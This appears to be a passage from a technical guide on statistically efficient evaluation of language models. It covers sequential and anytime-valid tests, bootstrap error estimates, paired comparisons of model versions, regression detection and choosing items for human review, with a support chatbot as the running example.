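$$\Lambda_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{p_1(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)},$$

where $p_0(X_i)$ is the probability of the $i$-th verdict under the null hypothesis and $p_1(X_i)$ is its probability under the alternative. The evaluator stops when the product rises above one threshold or falls below another. As Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

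Suppose the support company wants to decide between failure rates of 5% and 10%. Each failure is twice as likely at the 10% rate, so it doubles the product. Each pass multiplies the product by $0.90/0.95$, or about 0.95. To keep both error rates at about 5%, the company stops when the product reaches 19 or 1/19. By Wald's approximation, this takes about 130 reviews on average if the true failure rate is 10% and about 160 if it is 5%. A test with a fixed number of reviews and the same error rates needs about 290.

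However, the assistant's true failure rate is 7.6%, which is neither of the two rates the company named. At that rate, the test takes about 220 reviews on average and ends in favor of 10% about six times out of ten. Wald's proof covers only the two named rates.

### Evidence as a betting account

An e-process allows the same continuous checking without requiring a specific alternative hypothesis. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as the wealth of a player who bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the null were true. In that case the player's wealth isn't expected to grow, so a large gain is evidence against the null.

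Suppose the company wants to test whether at most 10% of answers to hard questions fail. It opens an account with one unit of play money, then draws hard answers at random for review. After each verdict it updates the balance:

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\big[1+\lambda_t(X_t-\mu_0)\big], \qquad E_0=1.$$

Here $X_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, $\mu_0$ is 0.10, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. The company can change the bet before each review, using the earlier verdicts but not the one it is about to see. The bet has to stay between 0 and 10 so that the balance can't go below zero.

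With a constant bet of 2, each failure multiplies the balance by 2.8 and each pass multiplies it by 0.8. The average multiplier is $0.1\times2.8+0.9\times0.8=1$ if exactly 10% of hard answers fail, and below 1 if fewer fail.

Some accounts will still grow by luck, but Ville's inequality (1939) limits how often this happens. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the balance ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so a threshold of 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If more than 5% of accounts could reach 20 and stop there, they alone would bring the average balance above 1, which is impossible when the bets are fair.

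The table follows the account through nine invented verdicts.

| Review | Verdict | Multiplier | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Fail | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 3 | Pass | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 4 | Pass | 0.8 | 1.43 |
| 5 | Fail | 2.8 | 4.01 |
| 6 | Pass | 0.8 | 3.21 |
| 7 | Fail | 2.8 | 8.99 |
| 8 | Pass | 0.8 | 7.19 |
| 9 | Fail | 2.8 | 20.14 |

After the ninth review the balance is above 20, so the company can stop and reject the claim that at most 10% of hard answers fail. This was quick because the true failure rate of 30% would usually produce fewer than four failures in nine reviews. With that rate and this bet, the balance takes a little over 20 reviews on average to reach the threshold.

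A poor choice of bet makes the test slower but doesn't cause more false alarms. If the company bet the maximum of 10, a single pass would empty the account. If it knew the true rate was 30%, it would make the account grow fastest by betting about 2.2, which gives the same multipliers as Wald's test of 30% against 10%.

The company can also stop at a balance of 7 and resume a week later, without correcting for having checked the balance. But a low balance doesn't show that the failure rate is below 10%. To show that, the company needs a second account in which it bets on passes.

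Accounts can also produce confidence intervals. The evaluator runs one account against each possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose accounts have never reached 20. This gives a series of intervals called a confidence sequence, and the chance that all of them contain the true rate is at least 95%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses similar accounts to choose between two models.

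### Choosing what to review and when to stop

Combining selection rules with early stopping creates more opportunities for error. *CELEUS* (2026) ran a synthetic test of an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which regroups the test items as results come in and calculates its intervals from those same results. When Cer-Eval stopped, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16% of the time.

A betting account needs an unbiased result at each step, so *CELEUS* proposes betting on an estimate for the whole pool. This estimate is like the step-by-step estimates behind LURE, except that a surrogate fills in the unreviewed answers and the newest verdict corrects the surrogate's predictions. Every remaining item's chance of selection is at least 40% of what it would be under uniform sampling.

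On three datasets with known answers, the method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels to get an interval five points wide than an e-process with plain uniform sampling did. Much of this saving came from drawing each item only once and treating its result as known afterward, which saved 37% to 46% of the labels without any surrogate or selection rule.

The method still needed about 3,200 to 5,800 labels, depending on the dataset. An evaluator who fixes the sample size in advance needs at most 1,537 uniformly chosen labels to get an ordinary 95% interval of the same width, whatever the model's accuracy.

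*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds several automated graders and chooses outputs for human review at random, as in active statistical inference. At first, every output has the same chance of review. Once the method has at least 30 human labels, it learns to predict how much human verdicts vary among outputs with similar grades, and makes each output's chance of review proportional to the predicted standard deviation. It also learns how much weight to give the graders' scores. An e-process then turns the corrected results into intervals that are valid whenever the evaluator stops.

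In one test, Gao and colleagues estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people's preferences in 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using three cheaper models as graders. Their method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten points wide, while the best competing method, which they had adapted to allow early stopping, needed 1,100. Across this dataset and two others, of political articles and news headlines, their method needed roughly 10% to 25% fewer labels.

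Again, choosing which outputs people review helped less than using the grades well. On synthetic data, learned review rates needed about 10% fewer labels than a constant rate. Reviewing outputs on which the graders were uncertain was no better than a constant rate, and reviewing those on which they disagreed was clearly worse. When both methods used a constant rate, Gao and colleagues' way of using the grades needed 36% fewer labels than standard prediction-powered inference with early stopping.

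As with prediction-powered inference, the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the graders are, but it requires that the outputs come from an unchanging population and that the human labels contain no errors. A support company that launches a new product halfway through its reviews would violate the first condition. The method also doesn't account for the cost of grading. If a fifth of outputs go to people, collecting 870 human labels requires grading more than 4,000 outputs.

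In the same experiments, the option to stop at any time made the interval wider. On the synthetic data, with a budget of about 2,000 human labels, the anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide on average, while an ordinary interval calculated once at the end was 3.4 points wide. Narrowing the anytime-valid interval to 3.4 points would take about 2.5 times as many labels. On Chatbot Arena, where the true agreement rate was about 62%, a fixed uniform sample of about 360 human labels would give an ordinary interval ten points wide without any graders.

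An evaluator who only wants a given level of precision should calculate the number of reviews in advance and stick to it. Anytime-valid methods are worth the trade-off when a clear result could end the work early, or when the evaluator can't commit to a number of reviews or a schedule for checking the results.

### Estimating the error of a single run

An evaluator who uses active testing needs to know how precise the result is, even when the number of reviews is fixed. A company runs the evaluation only once, so it can't measure precision as researchers can, by repeating an experiment hundreds of times and comparing the estimates with the known answer. It also can't use the simple formula for the standard error of a proportion, because the reviews have different weights.

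Berrada and colleagues estimate LURE's mean squared error with the bootstrap, a method that estimates variation by resampling the data. The evaluator multiplies each observed loss by its LURE weight, draws the same number of these weighted losses at random with replacement, and averages them. The evaluator draws and averages 1,000 times, then uses the variance of the averages as the estimate, because LURE has no bias and its mean squared error therefore equals its variance.

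The method was checked by running active testing 100 times and comparing the bootstrap estimates with the true mean squared error. Each estimate also had an approximate 95% interval, which describes the size of the estimation error, not the model's loss. The estimates were often poor with fewer than 100 labels. From 100 labels onward, the intervals contained the true mean squared error about 94% of the time in most runs, compared with 88% overall.

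The bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here. It treats the weighted losses as independent, but each draw changes the chances for the next one. For example, if the support company reviewed all 10,000 answers, LURE would give 7.6% with no error, but the bootstrap would still give a standard error of about 0.3 points. The dependence matters little when reviews cover only a small part of the pool.

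A bigger problem is that a few heavily weighted failures can determine the result. Suppose the company does 300 reviews using the square-root rule. It should find about 44 failures among the hard answers and three among the easy ones, which are weighted more heavily. That gives an estimate of 7.7% and a bootstrap standard error of 1.2 points. If it finds only one easy failure, the estimate drops to 6.7% and the standard error to 1.0. With six, they rise to 9.3% and 1.5. About one sample in five contains no more than one easy failure, so the company could well get an estimate that is too low and looks more precise than usual. If it stopped as soon as the bootstrap standard error fell below a target, it would tend to stop when the estimate was too low.

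## Comparing a new model version with an old one

When the support company updates its assistant, it has to decide whether to ship the new version. It can give both versions the same questions and compare their answers in pairs. If it instead compared failure rates on a separate random sample of answers from each version, one sample might happen to contain harder questions, which would distort the comparison.

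Suppose the old version fails on 7.6% of questions. The update fixes 6% of all answers and breaks 4%, so the new version fails on 5.6%. If the company reviews a separate sample of questions for each version, it needs about 1,231 reviews per version before it can expect the 2-point gain to reach two standard errors.

With pairs, a fixed answer scores +1, a broken one −1 and an unchanged one 0. The average score is 0.02 and its variance is $0.06+0.04-0.02^2=0.0996$, so the company needs

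$$n=\frac{2^2\times 0.0996}{0.02^2}=996$$

random pairs. That means reading 1,992 answers instead of 2,462. The saving is modest because this update changed so many answers. If it had fixed 2.5% and broken 0.5%, the gain would still be 2 points, but 296 pairs would be enough. Pairing helps most when the two versions fail on mostly the same questions.

Two standard errors is also a low threshold. If the true gain is exactly two standard errors, the measured gain will exceed the threshold only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about twice as many pairs.

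In nine out of ten of these pairs, the answer is unchanged, so reviewing them doesn't help the company learn which version is better. If it could identify and skip those pairs, 60% of the rest would favor the new version and 40% the old one. The average score would be 0.2 and the variance 0.96, so about 96 reviews would be enough. Multiplying the average score by the changed answers' share of the pool, 10%, gives the same 2-point gain.

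This shortcut works for classifiers. If two spam filters give an email the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so nobody has to check that email to compare them. Selection can therefore save a lot of labels when the outputs are categories. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) reports that on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs, its method for choosing among classifiers found a model within 0.1% of the best one's accuracy with 57% to 73% fewer labels than the best competing methods.

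### Why free text defeats the shortcut

Two versions of a chatbot rarely give identically worded answers, even when neither answer is better. In an example from *Compare without Despair* (2024), one model writes that a rise in cheap imports harms producers by pushing down prices and sales, while the other writes that the rise in low-priced imports is connected to the harm to producers. Each model's wording also varies from one attempt to the next, so different wording doesn't show that the models differ.

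Small differences in wording can also matter a great deal. If the refund deadline is 5 days in the old assistant's answer and 15 days in the new one's, only one answer is correct, but the two differ by a single character, so a program that compares the texts would probably classify the pair as unchanged.

The company could use an automated grader to flag pairs that seem to differ in quality. Suppose the grader flags 20% of pairs and catches every real change. If the flagged pairs form one stratum, the company needs about 196 reviews, all in that stratum. If the grader misses one change in ten, the company also has to sample the unflagged pairs, and it needs about 495 reviews with the best split between the strata. That is still half of 996, but a small share of missed changes undoes much of the reduction. The company also has to review some of the unflagged pairs to check whether the grader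 catches everything.

### The best sampling rule for a baseline and a challenger

An evaluator who can't identify the unchanged pairs with certainty can still make likely changes more likely to be reviewed. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived the rule that gives a significance test the best chance of detecting a real difference between two models. For a pool in which every item counts equally, the chance of selecting item $i$ should be

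$$q_i \propto \sqrt{E\big[(\ell_i^{\text{old}}-\ell_i^{\text{new}}-\Delta)^2\big]},$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\ell_i^{\text{new}}$ are the two models' losses on the item and $\Delta$ is the true difference between their average losses. The expectation allows for not knowing the correct answer yet.

The derivation resembles the one for estimating a single failure rate. Sawade and colleagues showed that, for large samples, the most powerful test is the one whose estimated difference has the lowest variance, and then found the probabilities that minimize this variance. The resulting priorities are very different. A question that both versions will certainly fail gets the highest priority when estimating a failure rate, but almost the lowest in a comparison, because the two versions' losses cancel.

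In the support company's case, the square root is 0.02 for an unchanged pair and almost exactly 1 for a changed one. If the company could tell them apart, it would be about 50 times as likely to select each changed pair as each unchanged one, and it would need about 138 reviews, compared with 96 if it skipped the unchanged pairs entirely. The rule requires more reviews because it is optimal for an estimate that divides by the sum of the importance weights and gives every item some chance of selection, so some reviews go toward estimating how common the changed pairs are.

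The rule also depends on quantities that are unknown in advance. Sawade and colleagues estimated them by averaging the two models' probabilities for each possible answer. If the evaluator has no such probabilities and assumes that two possible labels are equally likely, the rule reduces to sampling uniformly from the items on which the models disagree. For numerical predictions, a simple version selects each item with probability proportional to the gap between the two models' predictions.

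They tested the rule on spam filtering, object recognition, the mechanics of a robot arm and the age of abalone, repeating each evaluation 5,000 times. With two models, the rule picked the better one as reliably as uniform sampling did, using 70% to 90% fewer labels. The simplified versions did almost as well. In the abalone test with 800 labels, the difference between the models was significant at the 0.1% level more often with the selected sample than it was at the 10% level with the uniform sample.

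Sawade and colleagues also checked for false alarms by swapping the two models' predictions at random, which made the models equally good. With both selected and uniform samples, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below the test's significance level. These results are strong, but every output was a label or a number, so software could measure the models' disagreement directly.

### Reviewing the pairs that differ most

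For free text, several methods use the difference between two answers as a proxy for the difference in their quality. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) ranked pairs by the difference between the probabilities that the models gave to their own words, so that reviewers would see the most different pairs first and record fewer ties. The prompts came from four datasets covering casual conversation, common sense, sentence writing and trick questions, and up to ten people judged each comparison.

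The ranking worked best for two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, reducing ties among the top 20% of pairs by 55% compared with a random order. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22%. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, ranking by the same measure gave slightly more ties than a random order, while ranking by a related measure, cross-entropy, gave 10% fewer. Boubdir and colleagues explain that models from different families produce fewer ties to begin with. They also had to rescale these models' probabilities to make them comparable.

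The measure compares the probability each model assigned to the first token of its own answer, then the second, and so on, but it never compares the words themselves. Two contradictory answers would therefore look similar if both models assigned the same probabilities to their tokens. The measure may still predict ties, but not by detecting differences in meaning.

Fewer ties also don't guarantee a better decision. Boubdir and colleagues found that their ranking identified the better model using 20% to 30% of the judgments, while a random order sometimes put the worse model ahead. But in the Dolly comparison, the full set of judgments gave the two models ratings of 1,403 and 1,397. On the rating scale they used, a 6-point gap means the higher-rated model is expected to win about 51% of the time, so neither model was clearly better.

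Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation*, compare meanings instead. Their method, DiffUse, works as follows:

1. Both models answer every prompt in the pool.
2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each prompt, it subtracts one model's embedding from the other's. The result describes how the two answers differ.
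4. It groups similar differences into as many clusters as there are reviews to spend.
5. People review the pair closest to the center of each cluster, and the model with more wins is declared the better one.

Clustering pairs of outputs by how they differed, then reviewing one pair from each cluster, reduced the number of judgments needed by up to 75% compared with random selection. The tests covered 666 pairs of models and six datasets of summaries and answers to questions. Most differences between outputs were small, and often more than half of all output pairs fell into one large cluster. Because that cluster got a single review, just like a cluster with only a few unusual pairs, the sample contained far more large differences than the pool did. The researchers found that this helped because the model that was better overall won more consistently where the differences were large.

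DiffUse therefore overestimates the better model's lead, especially with few reviews. This makes it more likely to pick the right model. Weighting each cluster by its size would reduce the overestimate, but one review would then often account for more than half of the result.

The method can also miss errors that reviewing more of the most different pairs wouldn't reveal. Suppose an update rewrites and improves some answers to billing questions, but also introduces a few wrong numbers into otherwise identical answers about refunds. The rewritten answers would fill most of the clusters, and the wrong numbers would be hidden in the large cluster.

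Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that reviewing only the pairs of answers that differed most worked less well than clustering the differences, probably because those pairs were too unusual and too similar to one another. Clustering the prompts was not consistently better than random selection. They also suggest adding reviews until one model's lead looks too large to be chance. For example, if two models are equally good, a given model has about a 5% chance of winning at least eight of ten reviews from a pool of 500. But this calculation assumes random selection, and they acknowledge that it provides no guarantee for their method.

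The researchers used automated metrics instead of human judges in these experiments. They scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and treated the higher-scoring answer as the one people would prefer. This probably favored DiffUse, because two very different answers are unlikely to match the reference equally well, even though people can easily consider them equally good.

### Predicting which answer people will prefer

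Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues select prompts before either model has answered them, because producing answers to long or complex tasks can itself be expensive. Their method runs two betting accounts (e-processes), one that grows when reviewers prefer the new version and one that grows when they prefer the old version. With a 5% error rate, the first account to reach 20 decides the comparison.

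Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that a reviewer prefers the new version's answer to prompt $x$. Let $p(x)$ be the prompt's share of the target distribution and $q(x)$ its chance of selection. Each review multiplies the new version's account by

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\times\begin{cases}2\nu & \text{if the reviewer prefers the new version}\\ 2(1-\nu) & \text{if the reviewer prefers the old one.}\end{cases}$$

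The number $\nu$, between 0.5 and 1, determines the size of the bet. The method sets $\nu$ to the leading version's estimated win rate, up to a limit. The importance weight, $p(x)/q(x)$, keeps the probability of choosing the worse version at or below 5% even if the predictions $q$ is based on are poor.

To make the new version's account grow as fast as possible, the chance of selection should be

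$$q^{+}(x)\propto p(x)\left(\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\right)^{\pi(x)}.$$

This favors prompts on which people are likely to prefer the new version. The rule for the old version's account reverses the fraction. Because the winner is unknown at the start, the method mixes the two rules equally at first, then gives more weight to the rule for whichever account is ahead. It also selects some prompts without using either rule, so that every prompt has a chance of being chosen.

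Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts, on which people prefer the new version 90% and 60% of the time, so the overall win rate is 75%. With $\nu=0.75$, the rule selects the 90% prompt about 58% of the time and the 60% prompt about 42%. By their formula, this saves only about 9% of the reviews in the long run, even with perfect knowledge of people's preferences.

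The gain is small because the importance weight multiplies the whole balance. If the support company reviewed only the tenth of its answers that had changed, each would have a weight of 0.1, and the account would lose about 90% of its balance at every review. An account that applied the weight only to the verdict would avoid this loss. With the weight on the whole balance, the rule stays close to uniform sampling when two versions are almost equally good. Suppose the company's reviewers pick at random between equally good answers, so that the new version wins 51% of the time. An answer on which the new version is certain to win would then be only 4% more likely to be selected than one on which the old version is certain to win.

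In practice, an AI model has to predict the preferences. Gemini 3.6 Flash received the first 500 characters of every remaining prompt, along with ten earlier prompts and the winner on each, but none of the answers. It returned the ten prompts it rated most likely to separate the two models, with a probability of winning for each.

The researchers tested this on stored preferences from three datasets: LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), PPE (a smaller collection from the same site), and UltraFeedback (where an AI model supplied the preferences). The table shows how often each selection rule reached a decision with fewer reviews than uniform sampling.

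| Selection rule | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule, AI model's predictions | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| New rule, predictions learned from prompt embeddings | 54% | 48% | 44% |
| Preference uncertainty, learned predictions | 12% | 38% | 17% |
| Preference uncertainty, AI model's predictions | 35% | 41% | 68% |
| Least overlap in wording between the answers | 43% | 44% | 41% |

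The new rule with AI predictions was the only one to beat uniform sampling more than half the time on all three datasets. The standard error on LMArena was 7 points, so that result could easily be chance. The results on the other two datasets are a little more than two standard errors above 50%. These percentages don't show how many reviews the method saved. In a synthetic test it saved about 27%, but according to the researchers' formula, saving that much when comparing two similar models requires preferences that vary widely from prompt to prompt.

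Selecting by preference uncertainty favors prompts on which the prediction is closest to 50%. This can make sense for estimating a win rate, because verdicts on those prompts vary most. But it works poorly for deciding which model is better with these accounts, because an evenly split prompt favors neither model. In the two-prompt example, this rule would select the 60% prompt about 62% of the time. By the same formula, the comparison would then need about twice as many reviews as with uniform sampling.

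Poor predictions were also part of the problem. When the uncertainty rule used the AI model's predictions, its result on LMArena rose from 12% to 35%. On UltraFeedback, its result rose to 68%, above the new rule's 59%, although the uncertainty rule picked the right model slightly less often (95.4% against 97.5%). Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from their sampling rule and not just the AI model, but the UltraFeedback result doesn't support that conclusion for every dataset.

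Selecting the pairs of answers with the least overlap in wording did worse than uniform sampling, even though it was the only rule that could use the answers. The overlap measure, ROUGE-L, is based on words that appear in the same order in both texts, so the rule gives a paraphrase high priority and may miss a changed number. DiffUse compared meanings and picked varied examples, so its good results don't directly contradict this one. But DiffUse succeeded by exaggerating the better model's lead, and importance weights remove that advantage.

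The error guarantee may also not apply fully to the experiments. The published settings give ten shortlisted prompts a combined 99.9% chance of being selected. In a pool of 200 prompts, each shortlisted prompt would then have a weight of about 0.05, and nearly every review would cut both accounts by at least 90%, so they would almost never reach 20. The researchers presumably calculated the weights another way, perhaps within the shortlist only, in which case the guarantee might not cover the whole pool. The new rule with AI predictions picked the wrong model in about 8% of LMArena comparisons and 14% of PPE comparisons. Every method had low accuracy on PPE, which the researchers attribute to having fewer than 100 judgments for each pair of models.

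When the researchers used the method to rank many models, the AI calls for the predictions cost only 2 to 10 cents for each human review saved. For comparing two versions, though, the evidence for selecting prompts this way is much weaker than the evidence for using the same prompts for both versions. A team that tries this selection method should keep a uniform sample for comparison.

### Regressions hidden by a better average

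The support company's update is an improvement overall, but it breaks 4% of answers, or 400 in the pool of 10,000. Customers who relied on those answers will notice the failures more than the average gain. The company can't tell how many answers broke from each version's failure rate alone, because an update that fixed 2% of answers and broke none would give the same two rates. In a sample of 996 pairs, the company would expect about 60 fixed and 40 broken answers, enough to estimate the broken share to within about 1.2 percentage points. Reviewers have to mark each answer as a pass or a fail, because a preference between the two doesn't show whether the worse one is acceptable.

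In software testing, a regression is a test that passed before an update and fails after it. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, looked for regressions in tests of V-JEPA 2, Meta's model for understanding video. The model had to tell which of two videos was physically possible. The researchers changed only the software that scored the model, but regressions can also occur when the model changes. They ran each of 506 tests under four settings and counted how many settings gave the right answer.

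One revision raised accuracy from 48.5% to 51.1%, even though 114 tests got worse and only 100 improved. Accuracy rose because the calculation left out tests on which the four settings split two against two, and the revision produced more of these ties. The number of tests that most settings got right fell from 228 to 226. Comparing only the majority verdict on each test would have missed 43 of the 114 tests that got worse.

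*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) reports an even larger contrast in a text classifier. Retraining raised its accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 73%. But when software inserted extra spaces into 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly, 69% of the old version's predictions stayed the same, compared with 45% of the new version's. This kind of check needs no new human judgments, because extra spaces shouldn't change the answer. A chatbot team could run similar checks on rephrased questions, but someone would have to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

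An answer can change from a pass to a fail by chance, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If both versions fail a certain question 10% of the time, comparing one answer from each will show a regression 9% of the time, even though the failure rate hasn't changed. Running the old version twice on the same questions shows how often this happens by chance. For important questions, the company can collect several answers from each version.

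Comparing pairs of answers also reveals changes that no pass/fail test was designed to detect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups prompts by topic and collects answers from both versions. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference between the versions. To test that description, a second language model reads it with a single answer to a prompt that wasn't used to produce the description, then scores which version probably wrote the answer.

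If the description is accurate, the scores for the two versions should differ. The method tests this for every description and corrects for the number of tests, so that on average at most about 5% of the accepted differences should be false discoveries. To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a personality trait, such as a particular attitude or interest. They tried each of 36 traits four times, and the method identified the trait every time from at least one group of unrelated prompts.

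They then looked for side effects of real changes. In one case, they edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B. A standard test of the model's attitudes, which measures only its preference for "yes" or "no", showed almost no change. But in longer answers, the edited model often strayed into discussing Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because the edits included facts such as the capital of Albania. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

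In another case, the method compared Llama 2 with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. It found no differences with prompts about personality and values, but it accepted about 10 of 50 proposed differences with prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people and other subjects. The retrained model more often left blanks or made false statements. The effect was mild. Given one answer from each version, the method could use even the best description to tell which was which only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

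These results depend on the choice of prompts, and Pope and colleagues warn that the method can miss rare failures. A description is accepted if it helps tell the versions apart, so some of its details may still be wrong. The change it describes may also be harmless or even an improvement, so people still have to read the answers to decide whether the new behavior is a regression.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a simpler procedure, in which a language model lists the differences within each pair and software groups similar ones. The procedure discards a group unless one model accounts for at least 65% of the differences in it. This removes noise, but it can also remove regressions that occur alongside similar improvements. If the support company's update corrected 600 wrong answers and introduced 400 new ones of the same kind, the old version would account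 for only 60% of the errors, and the procedure would discard the group.

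## Ranking many models with few human judgments

Suppose the support company is choosing among eight models instead of two. If people score all eight answers to each question, the company has to choose the questions. If people pick the better of two models' answers, it also has to choose which two models to compare next. Scoring all eight answers to 300 questions takes 2,400 reviews. Comparing every pair of models on those questions takes 8,400, because eight models form 28 pairs.

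### Choosing the items on which people judge every model

Zouhar and colleagues used data from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, to test rules for choosing which items to evaluate. They used nine language pairs from 2023, each with 12 to 17 translation systems and about 500 to 1,100 texts. People had already scored the translations, so the researchers could check whether a subset gave the same ranking of systems as the whole set.

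Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, computes a p-value for one system being better than another, once on the subset and once on the whole set. Each pair of systems scores one minus the absolute difference between the two p-values, so values of 0.10 and 0.02 give 0.92. Averaged over all pairs, and over subsets of 5% to 50% of the texts, random selection scored 91.6% and the best selection rule scored 93.4%.

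Accuracy rises slowly with sample size, so random selection needs many more texts to close even a difference this small. The table shows how many texts each rule needed to match random selection, as a percentage of the number random selection used. Every rule except the one based on diversity relied on an automated metric. The last column comes from a second test, on 100 items from a summarization dataset.

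| Which items the rule picks | Translation | Translation, source text only | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric ranks the systems as it does on the whole set | 71% | 90% | 71% |
| Systems' outputs differ most in meaning | 77% | 79% | 89% |
| Metric scores vary most between systems | 81% | 97% | 83% |
| Average metric score is lowest | 85% | 107% | 74% |
| Difficulty times discriminability is highest | 87% | 92% | 100% |

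In the experiments, the best rule needed about 70% as many items as random selection to reach the same accuracy. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that about 70% of the test data gives the same result as all of it.

Random selection is a strong baseline because a system's average on a random subset tends toward its average on the whole set, without using a metric. All the systems are also scored on the same texts, so a difficult batch lowers all their scores. Systems that differ a lot in quality will be ranked correctly on almost any subset, so a selection rule can only improve the ranking of systems that are close in quality.

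The gains also vary from year to year. On ten language pairs from the 2024 competition, the rule that did best in 2023 averaged 90.7%, the same as random selection. It did worse than random on six of the ten pairs. Choosing diverse outputs averaged 91.2%.

Rules based on metrics that only count matching words or characters did no better than random selection, or worse. Even a good metric can overrate a system. The first rule in the table then favors texts that confirm the mistake, which makes people less likely to catch it. Zouhar and colleagues also advise against picking the texts with the lowest scores, because these take people longer to judge and put the systems that produced the low scores at a disadvantage.

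None of these rules suits a team that needs to know how good each model is. With random selection, a system's mean score on the subset differed from its score on the whole set by 0.008 on average. With these rules, the difference was 0.028 to 0.055.

### Item response theory

The last rule in the table comes from the design of school tests. Item response theory predicts how well a student, or here a model, will do on an item from the model's ability $\theta$ and three properties of the item:

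$$\hat r = \frac{c}{1+\exp[-a(\theta-b)]}.$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model gets half the maximum score $c$. The discriminability $a$ determines how steeply the score rises around that point. Zouhar and colleagues estimated all these values from metric scores, before using any human judgments.

Suppose two models have abilities of 1 and 2, and the maximum score is 1. On an item with $a=3$ and $b=1.5$, the formula predicts scores of 0.18 and 0.82, so the item separates the models clearly. With $a=0.5$ and the same difficulty, the predictions are 0.44 and 0.56, and people would have to judge many such items to see which model is better. With $a=3$ and $b=5$, both models score almost zero.

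The rule in the table ranks items by $a \times b$. The three products are 4.5, 0.75 and 15, so the rule would choose the item that both models fail. A more standard rule uses Fisher information, which is highest when an item's difficulty is close to the models' abilities. The two rules did about equally well in the 2023 data, at 92.6% and 92.5%, so the product's preference for items that are too hard seems to have done little harm there. Ranking by difficulty alone or discriminability alone was worse than random selection.

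### Choosing items before any model has answered

Sometimes an evaluator has to choose items before seeing any outputs. The organizers of a competition may not know which systems will enter, and running every model on a very large pool may cost too much. Zouhar and colleagues trained a language model on data from earlier competitions to predict an item's usefulness from the source text alone. Predicting how much the systems' outputs would differ worked best. This method needed 79% as many texts as random selection and was almost as good as measuring the differences directly. The predictor works only on texts similar to those it was trained on.

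An evaluator without past data can run a few of the models on the pool and select by their outputs. With outputs from only four models, choosing diverse outputs scored 92.6% against 91.8% for random selection, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the random baseline. Another method groups the source texts by meaning and takes one from each group, which requires no outputs or past judgments. It scored 92.3%, compared with 91.6% for random selection in that test.

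### Finding only the best model

A company that will deploy one model doesn't need to know which of the others came fifth. It can stop spending reviews on models that are clearly behind and look for questions that separate the leaders. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, present a method for this called SELECT-LLM. It gives each model $j$ a probability $p_j$ of being the best, equal at the start, and picks the prompt with the lowest value of

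$$\sum_j\sum_k p_j\,p_k\,s_{jk},$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between the answers of models $j$ and $k$. A person then supplies the correct answer, and each model's probability rises according to how closely its own answer matches.

For example, suppose models A and B each have a 45% chance of being the best, and C has a 10% chance. On one prompt, A and B give the same answer and C gives a different one. On another, A and C agree and B differs. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the sums are 0.82 and 0.505. The method picks the second prompt, which has the lower sum because the two leading models answer it differently.

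Durmazkeser and colleagues tested this with stored answers from 156 models on 23 datasets. For each dataset, they made 1,000 random draws of 200 to 1,000 prompts and defined the best model in each draw as the one with the highest average score. They counted the labels each method needed to pick the best model in every draw. SELECT-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest of five alternatives, including random selection. Because a method must succeed in all 1,000 draws, a few draws with nearly tied models can determine how many labels it needs.

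With fewer labels, SELECT-LLM can choose a model that is much worse than the best one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers measured this risk at the number of labels where SELECT-LLM picked the best model in 70% of draws. In the worst 5% of draws, its choice scored at least 14.4% below the best model. The corresponding gap for random selection with the same number of labels was 2.4%. Durmazkeser and colleagues report that their method had the lowest such gap in 64 of 92 comparisons. But 23 of the 92 use the number of labels at which SELECT-LLM always picks the best model, so its gap is zero by definition. It had the lowest gap, or tied for it, in 41 of the other 69.

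The labels were the datasets' reference answers, not human judgments of the models' answers, and software scored each model by exact match or by overlap in wording or meaning. Once a person has written a reference answer, software can score any number of models against it, whereas human review of eight models' answers takes eight reviews. Durmazkeser and colleagues state that their study doesn't cover human preferences.

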